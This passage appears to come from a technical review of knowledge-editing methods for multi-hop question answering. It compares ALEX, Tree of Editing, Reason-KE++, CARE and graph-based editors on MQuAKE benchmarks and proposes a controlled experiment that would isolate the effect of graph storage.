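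ALEX, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *ALEX*, replaces the search component of an existing editor. It groups the edits into clusters by meaning, 12 of them in the main experiments, and has a language model write several questions that each edit could answer. When a sub-question arrives, ALEX picks up to three clusters that are unusually similar to it. Within those clusters, it scores each edit $e$ for the sub-question $q$ by

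$$
\Psi(e) = 0.5\,\cos(q, e) + 0.5\,\max_{h \in H(e)} \cos(q, h),
$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $H(e)$ is the set of prepared questions for $e$. The second term lets "Where did hockey originate?" match a prepared question with similar wording, even if the edit itself uses different words. On the revised version of MQuAKE-CF-3K, clustering reduced the average number of edits to compare from 2,764 to 368.

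The table shows PokeMQA's scores with and without ALEX, in per cent, with a DeepSeek model.

| Test set | PokeMQA, M-Acc | PokeMQA, H-Acc | With ALEX, M-Acc | With ALEX, H-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 41.90 | 29.83 | 51.33 | 43.60 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K, revised | 45.00 | 32.90 | 53.50 | 47.43 |
| MQuAKE-2002 | 55.50 | 38.21 | 65.58 | 58.42 |
| MQuAKE-Hard | 39.00 | 25.78 | 79.20 | 74.35 |

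The choice of test set affects scores more than ALEX does on most of the sets. Moving from the original set to MQuAKE-2002 adds about 14 points to either editor's score, while ALEX adds about 10 on those two sets. Scores from different versions of the benchmark therefore can't show whether a graph works better than a flat memory.

ALEX gains most on MQuAKE-Hard, where every hop depends on an edit and one failed search breaks the chain. Links between edits should help most on these chains, yet ALEX doubled PokeMQA's accuracy by improving search in a memory without links. Wang and colleagues also report that ALEX found the right edit at least 98% of the time. If that figure holds for the sub-questions that arise in use, most of the remaining errors come from splitting the question, deciding when to use an edit and recalling unedited facts.

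Some of the paper's results for smaller models are unreliable. With Llama 2-7B on MQuAKE-CF-3K, it reports an M-Acc of 33.43% and an H-Acc of 36.80% for PokeMQA with ALEX, but by definition H-Acc can't exceed M-Acc. An error in the table is more likely than Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is that small models struggle to combine the facts they retrieve.

### Several reasoning paths instead of one

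MeLLo follows a single path, so one bad sub-question or irrelevant edit can spoil the rest. Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, propose Tree of Editing, which explores several paths through a flat memory:

1. From each point reached so far, the language model writes three possible sub-questions and answers them.
2. A retriever finds the nearest edit for each sub-question.
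3. A small classifier compares the edit with the model's answer. If it judges them unrelated, the answer stands. If it finds that they agree or contradict each other, the edit supplies the answer.
4. The editor scores each result for its relevance and usefulness to the main question and continues from the best two.
5. Once it has enough complete paths, it takes the answer from the path with the highest average score.

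The editor can thus recover from a bad sub-question if a better alternative is among the paths it keeps. RAE's beam search can recover from a bad graph edge in the same way.

Guo and colleagues compared the two directly on MQuAKE-CF with Llama-3-8B, and Tree of Editing scored 53.1% and RAE 48.3%. Part of the difference comes from exploring alternatives, since Tree of Editing fell to 42.0% when it could follow only one path. The classifier in step 3 matters even more. When Llama-3-8B judged the contradictions itself, accuracy fell by 15 points to 38.1%, a drop about three times the gap between Tree of Editing and RAE. The small classifier was right in 92.0% of its judgements and Llama-3-8B in 78.5%, which supports the view of Gu and colleagues that the answering model is a poor judge of when an edit applies.

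Tree of Editing also works on edits that don't fit into triples. DUNE, a benchmark of edits in ordinary language, includes a statement that surgeons transplanted a pig's heart into a human patient on a particular date. Tree of Editing correctly answered 93.3% of DUNE's questions about new information with Llama-3-8B. Guo and colleagues could not run RAE on DUNE because its edits don't provide the graph that RAE needs. This limitation doesn't show up on MQuAKE, because all of its edits come from a graph.

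### Training a model to reason over the edits

*Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the edits in the prompt and trains the model to reason over them. The prompt contains the edits the question needs and up to two irrelevant edits for each needed one. The model learns to write down the new facts, split the question into sub-questions, and answer them in order, all in a single response.

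Training starts with 718 worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. The score is

$$
R = \alpha R_{\text{process}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{outcome}},
$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ measures the final answer and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The process score rewards the right number of sub-questions, wording close to the benchmark's own sub-questions, and correct intermediate answers. Rewarding only the final answer gave an accuracy of 94.7%, but the model then wrote the right number of sub-questions for just 19.0% of questions. The full score raised that share to 94.9% and left final accuracy almost the same, at 95.5%.

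The table shows the scores of Reason-KE++ and RAE on MQuAKE-CF-3K with Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The first number in each cell is the score without irrelevant edits, and the second is the score with the largest number of irrelevant edits that Wu and colleagues tested.

| Editor | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 88.9 → 85.3 | 71.1 → 58.1 | 76.3 → 60.2 |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.9 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 94.3 | 98.8 → 88.0 |

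The test includes at most a few irrelevant edits, so the model barely has to search for the relevant ones. The scores therefore don't indicate how accurate it would be with thousands of edits in memory. They do show that a small trained model can connect edits given as an unlinked list. Reason-KE++ had an advantage in this comparison because its reinforcement learning used other MQuAKE cases with the same kinds of questions.

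Wu and colleagues also found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, the final answer is the object of one of the edits, so a model could sometimes pick it out without following the chain. When given only the relevant edits, RAE answered 95.0% of these cases correctly, which implies only about 53% of the rest. It also answered 92.5% of cases with three or four edits correctly, compared with 66.0% of cases with one, although in a large memory more edits would mean more chances to fail. When the model is given only the relevant edits, the unedited facts seem to be the harder part of the chain.

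### Checking the chain and going back

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same accumulation of errors with a system called CARE. One agent, a language model with its own role and instructions, selects a small group of candidate edits from the store. Another checks each step and the chain as a whole. If it finds a fault, CARE goes back and tries again, up to a fixed limit. In the Misery example, checking the whole chain could catch a path that skipped the author's citizenship, even if each step looked plausible by itself.

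Li and colleagues report that CARE outperforms earlier methods on MQuAKE-2002 and MQuAKE-Hard. Both sets exclude cases that contradict each other, so contradictions don't distort these results. But both sets contain few unedited facts, and they also overlap. *MQuAKE-Remastered* counts only 436 cases with four edits in the full counterfactual set, and 268 of them are among the original 3,000. Since all 429 cases in MQuAKE-Hard have four edits, at least 261 of them must come from those 3,000. Most of these are probably in MQuAKE-2002 too, because a chain without unedited facts is hard to contradict. Success on both sets is therefore weaker evidence than success on two independent sets would be.

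### Comparisons on the same test

The following table pairs editors that used the same data and language model. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Language model | With a graph | Without a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | Llama-3-8B | RAE, 48.3 | Tree of Editing, 53.1 |
| MQuAKE-CF | Qwen2.5-14B | RAE, 32.9 | Tree of Editing, 38.9 |
| MQuAKE-CF | GPT-4o-mini | RAE, 55.3 | Tree of Editing, 54.1 |
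| MQuAKE-CF | GPT-4o | RAE, 58.7 | Tree of Editing, 60.8 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K, edits in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | RAE, 72.6 | Reason-KE++, 95.5 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K, all edits | Llama 2-7B | KEDKG, 48.3 | PokeMQA with ALEX, 33.4 |
| Repaired MQuAKE-CF-3K, all edits | Qwen2.5-7B | GWalk, 66.7 | MeLLo, 23.1 |

In their main text, Guo and colleagues don't give the edit batch size for the first four rows, but they present the scores as a direct comparison. In the GPT rows, RAE used Llama-3-8B to search the graph. The KEDKG and ALEX scores come from separate papers, but the two papers' settings are probably the same, since the ALEX paper's score for plain PokeMQA is close to the one Gu and colleagues measured with all edits in memory.

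Graph editors don't consistently score higher than the others. They lead by a wide margin in the last two rows, but KEDKG has a trained splitter there and MeLLo has a weak gate. RAE scores higher than Tree of Editing, which has a stronger gate and explores alternatives, with one model and lower with three. Each pair of editors differs in several ways besides storage, so the table can't show whether the graph itself helps or hurts.

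RAE's scores also vary widely with the test. With Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues measured 48.3%, while Wu and colleagues measured 85.2% when the prompt contained no irrelevant edits. This 37-point difference, for the same editor and model, is larger than almost any gap between editors in the table.

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. KEDKG's advantage from trained question splitting had already shrunk with GPT-3.5, and current models should split MQuAKE's questions even better. That would further reduce the advantage graph editors get from planning, but not any advantage they get from how they store edits.

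### Putting every edit in the prompt

The simplest alternative to a graph is to put all the edits in the model's prompt and let it pick out the relevant ones. This works well with a single edit. Zhong and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B on the two kinds of compositional question in RippleEdits, using edits about popular entities. With the edit in the prompt, the model scored 85.1% on one kind and 67.6% on the other, compared with 85.7% and 81.8% for GWalk. On edits about recent or random facts, GWalk led by two to seven points.

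This approach failed in the published tests when the prompt had to hold many edits. Zhong and colleagues tested two versions, ICE and IKE, on their repaired benchmark. Both ran out of graphics memory with all the edits in the prompt. With the edits from 100 cases, most runs scored below 1% or also ran out of memory, and the best run on the 3,000-case set scored about 4%.

Wang and colleagues' DeepEdit paper tested the same two methods with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. ICE scored 16.1% with 100 cases and 8.5% with all 3,000. The model accepts only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the prompt for 3,000 cases can't have contained every edit.

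These results reflect the limits of older and smaller models. The 3,000 cases have 2,786 different edits, and a sentence such as "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" takes perhaps a dozen tokens. All the edits would take roughly 35,000 tokens, which many current models can read in one prompt. With every edit in the prompt, the model would need no entity linking or relation matching, and it could reread the list after working out each bridge entity. It might still miss an edit among thousands, as Vicuna apparently did when GMeLLo's accuracy fell with a hundred edits in the prompt. But if a current model did well, MQuAKE would be too small to show that an editor needs a graph, or any search. A graph might then be useful only for memories too large or too expensive to include with every question.

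### Changing only the storage

An experiment to isolate the graph would keep the edits, the language model and the question splitter the same and change only how the editor stores and finds facts. KEDKG's ablations lack this control, and none of the comparisons above provides it. Four versions of one editor would be enough:

1. **Flat list.** The editor compares each sub-question with every stored fact.
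2. **Index by subject.** The editor links the subject of each sub-question and compares only the facts about that subject.
3. **Connected graph.** The editor links the entity named in the question once, then follows edges from node to node.
4. **Long prompt.** The language model receives all the facts and the same sub-questions.

The first three versions need matchers trained on the same data, and each needs a threshold chosen on separate cases. All four versions should hold the same unedited facts. Otherwise the graph would get credit for knowledge from Wikidata that a flat list could store just as well in sentences.

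Existing studies combine the benefit of grouping facts by subject with the benefit of linking them, and the second version separates the two. KEDKG and GWalk use their graphs only as this kind of index. If the index did much better than the flat list, that would show that grouping helps. Only a further gain from the connected graph would show that the links help too.

The test data also need a different fix, because deleting contradicted cases removes many of the unedited hops for which a merged graph is most useful, and masking gives every question its own memory. Researchers could instead keep one memory for all the questions and recompute the expected answers from the fully edited facts. The expected answer to the Housemarque question would then become "Tolkien". Researchers would have to drop a case only if its new chain ended early because a fact was missing.

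Each phrasing should count separately, and the main score should be H-Acc, so that lucky answers don't hide differences in retrieval. The number of edits should range from a handful to many thousands. If the graph prevents crowding in the search, the flat list should fall further behind as the number of edits grows. ALEX's retrieval results suggest that the flat list may not fall far behind at MQuAKE's size when the sub-questions name their subjects.

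The connected graph should perform better relative to the index as chains get longer, because it links only one name per question. If linking and relation matching each succeed 95% of the time, the graph would score about 11 points higher on four-hop questions, and a few hundred such questions would be enough to detect the difference.
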